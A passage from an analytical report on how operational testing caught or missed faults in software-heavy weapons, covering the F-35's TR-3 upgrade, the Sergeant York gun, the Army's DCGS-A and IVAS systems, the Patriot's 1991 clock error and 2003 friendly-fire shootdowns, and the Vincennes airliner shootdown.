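A year later the services relented and agreed to accept aircraft with a truncated version of the software, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the entry for fiscal 2024. The programme had made the software more stable by disabling combat capabilities that older F-35s already had. The services had 41 TR-3 aircraft by the end of September 2024 and 158 a year later, none of them combat-capable. By then the programme office had produced two versions of the TR-3 software for delivery to squadrons and designated both unsuitable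 for operational testing.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reported that 174 aircraft not capable of combat had been accepted by May 2025, presumably including aircraft for other countries. The auditors found problems with hardware as well as software. The design of the new processor had been immature, and a set of sensors that detects missiles was still in testing. Test pilots also found that the TR-3 software did not start reliably, because of both hardware and software flaws. Lockheed expected to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late. Even after cutting back Block 4, the programme did not expect to finish it before 2031, five years after the original date for the full version.

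Software problems have affected F-35s in service. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, the share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 per cent, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 per cent, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Problems with spare parts account for much of the decline. But Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 decline to new aircraft that could not yet carry out all their missions because of software problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

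### ALIS and its replacement

The testers also wanted to know whether a squadron could keep flying if it lost ALIS. They planned a 30-day demonstration, but in fiscal 2022 they could not find a unit to take part. In August 2023 a unit maintained four aircraft for six flying days with its squadron servers disconnected. It had time to prepare, which it might not have in a war, and it needed three more flying days afterward to update its records. The maintainers found Lockheed's instructions useful but incomplete. A further test in the summer of 2024 cut the link between the squadron's servers and the national hub.

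The programme is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). It first planned to move all the ALIS software in one update, then decided to move it in pieces, with a release every six months. In February 2024 squadrons were receiving ODIN servers that still ran ALIS software. Maintainers said the new machines were faster, but many of the usability problems from the initial operational test remained. In its fiscal 2025 entry, DOT&E still urged the programme to fix cyber weaknesses in ALIS and verify the fixes before moving the software to ODIN. The test team had run only three of the nine F-35 cyber tests planned for that year, mainly because it had lost staff.

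### What the findings changed

The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 a month after the test office signed its report. This was the biggest decision the report could have influenced, and the Pentagon announced it on 12 March 2024 (Defense Daily, *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies*). In testimony published by the House Armed Services Committee (2024), the F-35 programme's chief called that March one of the most significant months in the aircraft's acquisition history.

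Members of Congress had little chance to use the report. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says the armed services committees had only brief access to the highly classified document. Schmidt told the House subcommittee in April that the test had been adequate, but he had recused himself from matters involving Lockheed products and could only take written questions for his office to answer.

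POGO obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In November, Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) highlighted the aircraft's poor reliability and inaccurate guns, and unresolved concerns about cyber attack. The office's annual report left out the findings on effectiveness, so its public account doesn't show whether the Pentagon went against the testers' main conclusion when it approved full production.

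A damning test report might not have mattered much by then. Lockheed had been building F-35s for nearly 13 years, and the American services already had 649 of the 2,470 they planned to buy. The law doesn't allow full-rate production until the test report is complete, but the Pentagon had bought those 649 during what was officially low-rate production. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production, the services had stopped accepting new aircraft because of TR-3.

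Programme officials told GAO that they had deliberately chosen to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time, and that this explained most of the cases in which Lockheed delivered aircraft that did not fully meet the contract. GAO counted 830 different departures from the contract, of which 475 were still open in March 2025. The figure isn't a count of software faults, since many of the departures concern parts that crack or wear out early. The officials said they took the TR-3 aircraft because they thought it too risky to leave more than 100 fighters parked at the contractor's sites, and because pilots could train in them while Lockheed worked on the software. The programme also complained that one of the testing office's reports had not adequately covered the corrective action already under way, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness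 Degraders’*.

This defence has some merit. An update can repair a software fault without sending the aircraft back to the factory, so it can make sense to accept sound hardware first and finish the software later. Older aircraft can also receive new computers. In June 2026 a Navy depot delivered the first F-35Bs it had converted to TR-3 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). The aircraft is also evidently useful despite its faults. Senior Air Force officials praised its performance in combat in the Middle East (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). These officials have an interest in the aircraft's reputation, but combat is still better evidence of usefulness than a list of defects.

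However, the argument depends on the repairs arriving, and they have usually been late. The TR-3 hardware also had problems. GAO has identified the overlap between development and production as a major cause of the programme's rising costs and delays. The programme withheld about $5 million for each aircraft that wasn't combat-capable, which gave Lockheed a reason to finish the work. But it also redirected on-time delivery bonuses that Lockheed had failed to earn into payments for other work by the company. More than $100 million of that money went towards improving the laboratories that test the software. The testing office had been calling for better laboratories, so the money may have met a real need, even if the arrangement was generous to a contractor that had delivered late.

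Test findings did affect decisions about individual software versions. The programme and the services never released version 30R05 to squadrons, partly because it had significant unresolved faults. In February 2024 the test team halted operational testing of 30R08. Limited testing resumed that October, but the team waited until September 2025 for a more stable build before running the full mission trials. Faults also led the services to refuse deliveries of TR-3 aircraft for a year. They did so after developmental tests and acceptance checks, before any operational test of TR-3 had begun.

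## Which other faulty software systems did testing stop or change?

Operational tests helped end the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun program in 1985. They also led the Army to strip down and rebuild an intelligence system after 2012 and to redesign an infantry headset after 2022. All three systems relied heavily on software, as the F-35 does, but in these cases bad test results changed what the Army bought.

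### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, also known as DIVAD, to travel with its tanks and defend them against helicopters and attack aircraft. The gun had a crew of three and twin 40-millimetre barrels on an old tank chassis. A radar searched the sky and classified what it found, and a computer aimed the barrels. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account published before the final tests, said the soldiers would do little more than switch the gun on and fire when the computer signalled. The Army planned to buy 614 guns for about $4 billion.

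To get the gun quickly, the Army put off much of the testing until after production had begun. It chose a design by Ford Aerospace in May 1981 and placed the first production order a year later. The contract let the Army order more guns at fixed prices on set dates, regardless of how the gun was performing. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) concluded that these prices pressured officials to keep ordering despite known technical problems.

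Early trials went badly. In *Statement of Henry W. Connor*, Connor (1984) told the Senate on GAO's behalf about a durability trial that was meant to cover 4,000 miles and 15,000 rounds. The gun broke down so often that it travelled less than 300 miles, and it had fired only about 3,600 rounds when time ran out. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army reported only that the testers had completed fewer events than planned. In September 1984 the contractor's own assessment still showed shortfalls in classifying targets, in reaction time and in hitting aircraft that weren't manoeuvring.

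Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered a limited test that July, which lasted five days and used three guns. GAO considered the results inconclusive because the test was too small and its conditions were not realistic enough. In September Weinberger held back further production until the Army had run a fuller test.

The Army did so from April to June 1985. It staged 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each, in which either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun protected friendly forces from air attack. The Army would judge the Sergeant York effective if losses were 27 to 36 per cent lower than with the Vulcan. A separate developmental test, which ended in May, checked whether the Sergeant York met its contract.

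The gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications in that developmental test. Two of the specifications it missed concerned identifying incoming objects correctly, and the details were classified. The gun ran for about 21 hours between failures instead of the specified 37. In the simulated battles it was available for at most 64 per cent of the time, against a requirement of 90 per cent. The Army's testers put the figure at 33 per cent when they counted the time it would have spent waiting for spare parts and paperwork. The gun brought down too few helicopters, and the forces it was protecting suffered large losses.

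Helicopters could attack those forces effectively while hovering beyond the Sergeant York's range. The Pentagon pointed out that the Army had not designed the gun to shoot that far. Better software would not have extended its range, which complicates its reputation as a failure of automation. The identification faults may have mattered too, but the public record doesn't show how much.

The evaluators disagreed about what the trials meant. The Army's experimentation centre worried that 51 trials were too few and too varied, so it gave more weight to the Sergeant York's 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft. It judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency left out trials in which the aircraft posed no threat, and found that the gun met the standard, though it acknowledged the standard's limitations. The office of the Secretary of the Army then issued the Army's official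 position that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but had some shortcomings.

The Pentagon's testing office, then less than two years old, reviewed the same data and found only a marginal improvement. Its director, Jack Krings, told reporters that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat", according to Time.

The Pentagon disputed GAO's description of the Army's evaluations. It said the experimentation centre had taken only an early look, before anyone had analysed all the trials in detail, and that the later Army evaluators had better data. That could explain why the Army's verdict softened, but not why the testing office remained unconvinced.

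Weinberger accepted the testing office's conclusion and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reports that he said it was "not worth the additional cost" and that stopping would save $3 billion. Congress had left him little choice, because it had made further money conditional on his certifying that the gun met or exceeded its contract specifications, and the gun had just failed to meet 22 of them.

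Ford's warranty required the company to fix failures to meet the contract, but not poor results in an operational test. The Army could therefore have ended up with a gun that met every specification but did not protect its tanks. GAO's *Line-of-Sight Forward Air Defense* describes the competitive test of four candidates that the Army later ran to fill the gap. This time the Army looked for a system that was already in production or needed little development.

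In a popular story, the Sergeant York locked on to a latrine fan. Washington Monthly credits the story to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the trade paper *Defense Week*, and says Ford officials asked him to call the target a "building fan" or "exhaust fan". Their request suggests that something like this happened. But GAO's testimony and report don't mention a fan, and the story was published before the 1985 trials that led to the weapon's cancellation.

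The same magazine reported that in July 1984 the gun could not hit a helicopter drone until testers fitted the drone with four reflectors to strengthen its radar reflection. Army officers explained that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert replied that the reflectors strengthened the reflection far more than the difference in size required. GAO confirmed that the July test lacked realism, but did not say whether the reflectors were the reason.

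### The Army's intelligence system

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) is meant to help intelligence analysts combine many reports, such as intercepted messages, drone video and tips from informants, into one picture of the enemy. Its software has to work out when several reports concern the same person, vehicle or unit, which analysts call fusion. The Army also wanted DCGS-A to bring together 16 older applications.

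The Army first tested this version in an Arizona laboratory in August and September 2011. The software could fuse reports about units, equipment, facilities and events, but users had to fuse reports about individuals and organisations by hand. An essential function failed every 3.8 hours on average, while the requirement was 160 hours between failures. Software caused 15 of the 16 failures. The testing office still judged the system mature enough to enter production in preparation for its operational test, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2012 entry, *Distributed Common Ground System*.

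In May and June 2012, a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division used DCGS-A in the field at Fort Stewart, Georgia. The system had one part for top-secret intelligence and another for material at the lower "secret" level. In the laboratory, a single secured door had connected the two. At Fort Stewart, the brigade separated them with coils of barbed wire and guarded entrances, as it would in a war. Only the top-secret part had the fusion software, but most of the reports that needed fusing were in the secret part. Analysts had to walk back and forth and pass data through a security filter, and they struggled to produce a single picture of the enemy.

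The testing office judged the system not effective, mainly for this reason. It also judged the system unsuitable, because a server restart or a failure interrupted key tasks about every eight hours and operators often had to redo lost work. The analysts who chose targets and those who studied enemy signals had not received enough training. The system was also not survivable, because it was vulnerable to cyber attack.

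The laboratory trial could have given some warning about the layout. But the procedures and training there were so immature that the testers concentrated on those and never properly followed an intelligence task from start to finish. The testing office had approved the trial's plan, so the office's independence did not prevent the oversight.

The Army's own test command reached almost the same verdict, calling DCGS-A "effective with significant limitations, not suitable, and not survivable", according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012).

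The Army responded by removing the top-secret part and repairing the worst cyber weaknesses, and called the result Release 1. Users could still fuse reports, but with more manual work. In a memo of 1 November, the testing office advised that Release 1 would be at least as good as the systems troops already had. The Washington Times (2012) obtained the memo and reported it as a failing grade for a system that troops in Afghanistan had already criticised as slow and unreliable. That grade applied to the version the brigade had tested. The Pentagon approved full deployment on 14 December, after the Army had made these changes.

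A later version, Release 2, restored the top-secret part and put fusion tools on both sides. For its test at Fort Bliss in May 2015, the testers wrote ten story lines about enemy activity and planted clues to them in a database holding terabytes of other intelligence. One story line was about a factory for roadside bombs. The brigade found and destroyed the factory much sooner than expected, so the enemy side set up a second one. The brigade destroyed that one too, and was preparing to attack a third when the test ended.

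DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) judged Release 2 effective, but its evidence was stronger for fighting insurgents than for conventional war. DOT&E could confirm that analysts had taken the expected steps in all five insurgent story lines, but in only two of the five conventional ones. Part of the problem was the Army test command's record-keeping. The command handed over 6,090 files and said it had enough data for only 61 of the 113 measures in the test plan.

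The office called Release 2 suitable as long as the Army trained its users intensively. The test brigade had received about as much training as an average unit would get in 18 to 24 months, and its intelligence officers compared the demands to those of running a tank crew. Even so, users rated the system's usability at 49 to 50 on a standard scale where commercial firms consider 70 acceptable. A tool for handling informants' reports lost about 130 hours of work in two incidents, and the analysts asked to use other software instead. Some battalion analysts tracked the fighting with pencil and paper and updated the database afterward. The office still found the system not survivable, but blamed the Army networks it was connected to.

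The system had a major failure every 28 hours on average, compared with every 16 hours in 2012. The new figure is based on only eight failures, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14 to 65 hours, so the failure rate may not have changed. The Army had also dropped the 160-hour requirement after the 2012 test, which left the system without a reliability standard.

### The infantry headset

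The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset that Microsoft adapted from its HoloLens goggles. Its see-through screen displayed maps, a compass, night-vision images and the view from the soldier's weapon sight. The Army expected it to help infantry find their way, spot the enemy and shoot better, and planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

The Army let soldiers try IVAS prototypes from early on. Congress cut the programme's procurement money, and the testing office's report on a trial in late 2019 supported some of its concerns. The Army replied that it had fixed most of the faults or would fix them before fielding, according to Janes' *US Army IVAS problems fixed since DOT&E findings*. Roque's later article, *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds*, described soldiers who had headaches, nausea and neck strain in another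 trial and could not complete essential combat tasks.

In December 2020 the Pentagon authorised the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it fixed the known problems and checked the repairs before fielding them. The Army postponed its main trial from September 2021 to May 2022 to make time for this work. The trial was an operational demonstration, which serves as the operational test for prototypes on the fast procurement route.

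An infantry company carried out the demonstration at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. It went on two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition with each set of equipment on three ranges, by day and by night. They shot individually, in pairs and as squads.

DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the entry for fiscal 2022, reports that the company did better on its missions with the old equipment. Three missions are too few to show how large the difference was, but soldiers shooting in pairs on a range also hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. They complained of poor vision in low light, a narrow field of view, difficulty shooting and trouble telling friends from enemies. Essential functions failed as often as they had in two earlier versions.

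Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain, headache or nausea. The figure of 80 per cent often mentioned in news reports applies only to the soldiers who felt discomfort, more than 80 per cent of whom had symptoms in less than three hours (Stars and Stripes, 2022). A claim that IVAS failed four out of six elements of one test has weaker support. It came from an unnamed Microsoft employee, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's HoloLens headsets are giving US Army testers nausea*, and the testing office's public entry does not include that score.

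The Army said the term "physical impairment" overstated the problem, though it promised significant improvements in comfort and fit, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The objection is partly fair, since a soldier with mild eyestrain can still fight, but it doesn't account for the missed targets. The Army also had the full 79-page report marked as controlled information, so outsiders could not see how many targets the soldiers missed or how severe their symptoms were.

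Federal Times' *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022) noted that Nickolas Guertin, then the testing director, urged the Army to put improvements ahead of wider fielding. He did not call the headset a failure. The Army had already begun to change its plans in August 2022, two months before the testing office finished its report, when it agreed to accept some of the first 5,000 sets and decided to send headsets to units focused on training. It planned another 5,000 sets of version 1.1, which would have a better low-light sensor. Full production would wait for version 1.2, which would have a new physical design.

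In April 2025 the Army cancelled the operational assessment of IVAS version 1.2, due that month, and let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. It stopped testing, making and fielding IVAS. It renamed the planned successor Soldier Borne Mission Command and invited proposals from industry. DOT&E listed these decisions in March 2026 without giving a reason. The 2022 demonstration clearly led to the redesign, but the end of the programme three years later may have had other causes. The public record doesn't show whether the redesign would have stopped soldiers feeling sick.

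### When a finding changed a decision

A bad result changed the decision in all three of these cases, so they can't show how often that happens. They are more useful for working out why it happened.

Each system had done fairly well in an easier trial shortly before. The Sergeant York met 86 per cent of the specifications that engineers checked. DCGS-A got through its laboratory trial, and IVAS met its main reliability requirement in March 2022, in a trial run by its own programme manager. The worst problems appeared when ordinary soldiers had to do the whole job under realistic conditions. An analyst at work will discover that the fusion software he needs is on the far side of a guarded fence, which an engineer in a laboratory won't, and a soldier has to wear a headset for hours to find out that it makes him ill.

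The testing office's independence mattered more for reporting the faults than for finding them. Army organisations ran all three tests and collected most of the evidence. The Army's experimentation centre had judged the Sergeant York ineffective before the testing office did. But the Army's official position was much more favourable, and without the testing office Weinberger might have received only the Army's position. Independence made less difference to the verdict on DCGS-A, because the Army's own testers disagreed with the office only about effectiveness.

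It also helped to compare new equipment with old. Weinberger only had to decide whether the Sergeant York's marginal improvement over existing equipment was worth $3 billion. Comparison with existing goggles similarly made the IVAS results hard to explain away. For DCGS-A, the comparison favoured the programme, because a reduced system only had to be as good as what troops already had.

In each case, the Army also still had a major decision to make about buying or deploying the system. It had ordered 146 of its 614 Sergeant Yorks, but Weinberger had suspended the next order. It had not yet deployed DCGS-A widely, and it had permission to buy at most a tenth of the headsets it wanted. But the number already bought can't fully explain why testing stopped or changed these programs, because when the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35, the services had received about the same share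 of their planes as the Army had ordered of its Sergeant Yorks. Weinberger had asked for the 1985 Sergeant York test to decide whether to continue the program, and Congress had made funding depend on the result.

No such test preceded the first production order for the Sergeant York, in 1982. GAO recommended that future accelerated programmes look for major weaknesses before their first production order. The Pentagon agreed but thought its existing rules were enough. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, because the programme it applied to no longer existed.

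The Air Force responded very differently to bad test results for its own version of the DCGS intelligence system. After the testing office judged one version neither effective nor suitable in March 2010, the Air Force fielded the parts that worked and kept developing the rest. In the Department of Defense's *Air Force Distributed Common Guard System* (2014), a memo on a later test, the testing director complained that the problems from 2010 remained. He reported in the Department of Defense's *Air Force Distributed Common Guard System Release 3.0 Operational Utility Evaluation* (2016) that another release had been available 33 per cent of the time, against a requirement of 98 per cent. The Air Force had still not run a comprehensive test of the whole system since 2010. Fielding the system in pieces may have let the Air Force avoid a single large decision that a bad test could hold up.

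## Which failures did testing miss, or report without result?

In 1991 a clock fault that testing had missed kept a Patriot air defence battery from firing at an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, although earlier operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while its combat system, according to the Navy, was supplying accurate data.

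A failure can get past testing because nobody tested the conditions that cause it, because testers reported a fault that nobody fixed, or because the fault lies in how the crew and the machine work together. The Patriot, an early autonomous weapon that in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, has had all three kinds of failure.

### The clock at Dhahran

The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. It expected a battery to operate for a few hours and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in one place for long periods and defended against Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

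GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to the way the Patriot's computer handled time. When the radar detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the target's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, the small region where a Scud would appear next. The computer then ignored everything outside the gate and treated an object inside it as a confirmed Scud.

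The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers from the moment the system started. To use that count in the calculation, the computer had to convert it into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011…, with the digits 0011 repeating for ever, and the computer could store only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, which makes each tenth of a second slightly too short:

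Error per tenth of a second = 0.1 − 838,860/2²³ = 0.0000000954 seconds

Tenths of a second in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

Error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate would shift:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
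| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. This is somewhat faster than the speed GAO gives for a Scud, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials said the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. On 25 February 1991 the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. Its gate had shifted by about 250 per cent on the same scale, and the battery did not fire.

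Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The Army had known about the error for two weeks. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. The Israeli data showed that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Patriot project office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but assumed that other users weren't running their batteries continuously for eight hours or more. It did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking Scuds. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

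The project office ran an endurance test after the war to check that long running times caused no other problems. GAO mentions no earlier endurance test, and the office's surprise at the Israeli data suggests that there hadn't been one. A trial of a day or two against simulated Scuds should have revealed the error. Testers working from the Patriot's original requirements had little reason to run one, because those requirements described a battery that kept moving, and the testing hadn't been updated to match how the Patriot was now used.

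Accounts differ on why the correction arrived late. Army officials told GAO that wartime air and ground transport had taken time to arrange. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the Army gave the correction too little priority because specialists doubted that anyone would run a Patriot for so long. Both explanations may be right, but slow transport would have mattered much less if the warning had included an instruction to restart the system every few hours.

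### Two aircraft in 2003

After the Gulf War, the Army's project manager for the Patriot said the system had been successful against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind that figure did not support it.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had the mission of shooting down ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

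Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

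The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing factors. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have shown. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the traffic around it.

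The inquiry believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. It said the crew had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who led a study of the human side of the shootdowns, put the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference affects how much blame the crew deserve, because they could have done some checking in a minute but almost none in ten seconds.

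Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a Patriot could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed in early April. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

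In a third incident, which happened between these two, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy battery. Nobody was hurt.

The Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and judged the missile defence a substantial success. But the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still a large share of the 11 times American Patriots fired.

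### What earlier tests had shown

Operational tests before the war had found that the Patriot misclassified what it was tracking. The main public evidence is *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley's team reviewed about 20 years of assessments and test reports from MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had revealed the problem, that software upgrades did not fully fix it, and that the findings did not reach crew training or tactics. Ding cites a more specific statement by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons. According to Scharre, testers had identified the risk that the Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado.

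In 1992 Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, so he had some interest in showing that the accidents were foreseeable. But he also blames his own colleagues for failing to press the point when they saw signs of trouble in test results. The Army's inquiries into the shootdowns are classified, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests had produced the fault or how clearly the testers had reported it.

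The developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and no test checked whether they could. Officials tended to treat poor performance by operators as an isolated training problem that units could correct later, but Hawley says that in most cases nobody corrected it.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode of Patriot's electronic query system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The British inquiry, however, found that the Patriot's query system was working when the battery queried the Tornado; the fault in that case was in the aircraft.

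The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to attribute to a known fault. In 2007 Hawley said the Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he said the crew had fired at a false track and the interceptor had hit the aircraft by chance. If the later account is right, fixing the misclassification problem might not have saved the pilot. Ding reports one explanation, that several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft and their pulses produced false missile tracks. Testers would have needed to run several batteries together to find this, but a shortage of simulators limited them to one at a time in the Patriot's initial operational test.

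After the war the Army wrote new software to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq, and tested it operationally in about 2006. Hawley, an evaluator in that test, reported that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still too frequent. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Yet the request to release the software said, in Hawley's summary, that "all is well with the system", and mostly ignored the human problems. In 2017 he wrote that friendly-fire incidents were still occurring in operational tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

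### Why crews trusted the machine

The Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where the operator can only intervene to stop one. The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic control made sense there because there were few friendly objects to hit and very little time to act. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly fighters and ambiguous radar tracks. Hawley complains that its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

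When the Patriot entered service in the 1980s, crews were instructed not to use its automatic mode. That changed with the Scud attacks of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley believes the Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds made the Army complacent. The Army later used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

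The British inquiry said the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising threats in general, but not false alarms or the specific threats in Iraq. A US Army inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and said the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Both can be true if the crew had completed all the required training and the requirement was too low.

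Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's advice. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre and asked for Hawley's study, worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation". Vane also asked how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this problem, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for its rare mistakes. He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if officials can say a human is in control.

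An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready. It believed he had enough information to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army had taught them. The Defense Science Board also put much of the blame on the design. It said the Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

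Hawley accepts, however, that a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every decision. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for asking permission to be practical, and he thinks it was lucky that no more came.

Operational tests could have revealed how much the crews relied on the computer, but the Army's test planners classified soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance. At the test in about 2006, Hawley found that testers concentrated on hardware and software and wanted to assess the operators mostly through questionnaires. Soldiers who have just learned a system may not know what they are missing, so their answers can't replace measuring how often they stop a wrong shot.

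### The Vincennes and the Aegis tests

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came only about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks and classifies aircraft and can automate much of an engagement. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Investigators attributed this mainly to human error under stress. One explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that suggests otherwise.

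Ding describes other explanations in which the software played a larger part. Aegis labels each radar contact with a track number. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the events for a 1992 master's thesis, found that the system may have automatically given the airliner a new number. Its old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. Alternatively, someone may have read the airliner's decreasing distance as its altitude.

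The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work it out in their heads or on paper by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, told Ding that he had argued for an indicator and lost. Managers objected that the screen had little room, that operators already had a lot to read, and that the radar's beam would make the indicator unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one. Some of these objections were reasonable, but without the indicator Aegis could supply accurate data, meet its specification and still be easy to misread.

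GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) came out three weeks after the shootdown, but its fieldwork had ended in March, so hindsight can't explain its findings. It reviewed the operational tests of six weapons, including Aegis. GAO examined the version for a new class of destroyer, although Time described it as the one used by American ships in the Persian Gulf. The report's criticism is therefore good evidence of how the Navy tested Aegis in that period, but only indirect evidence about the Vincennes.

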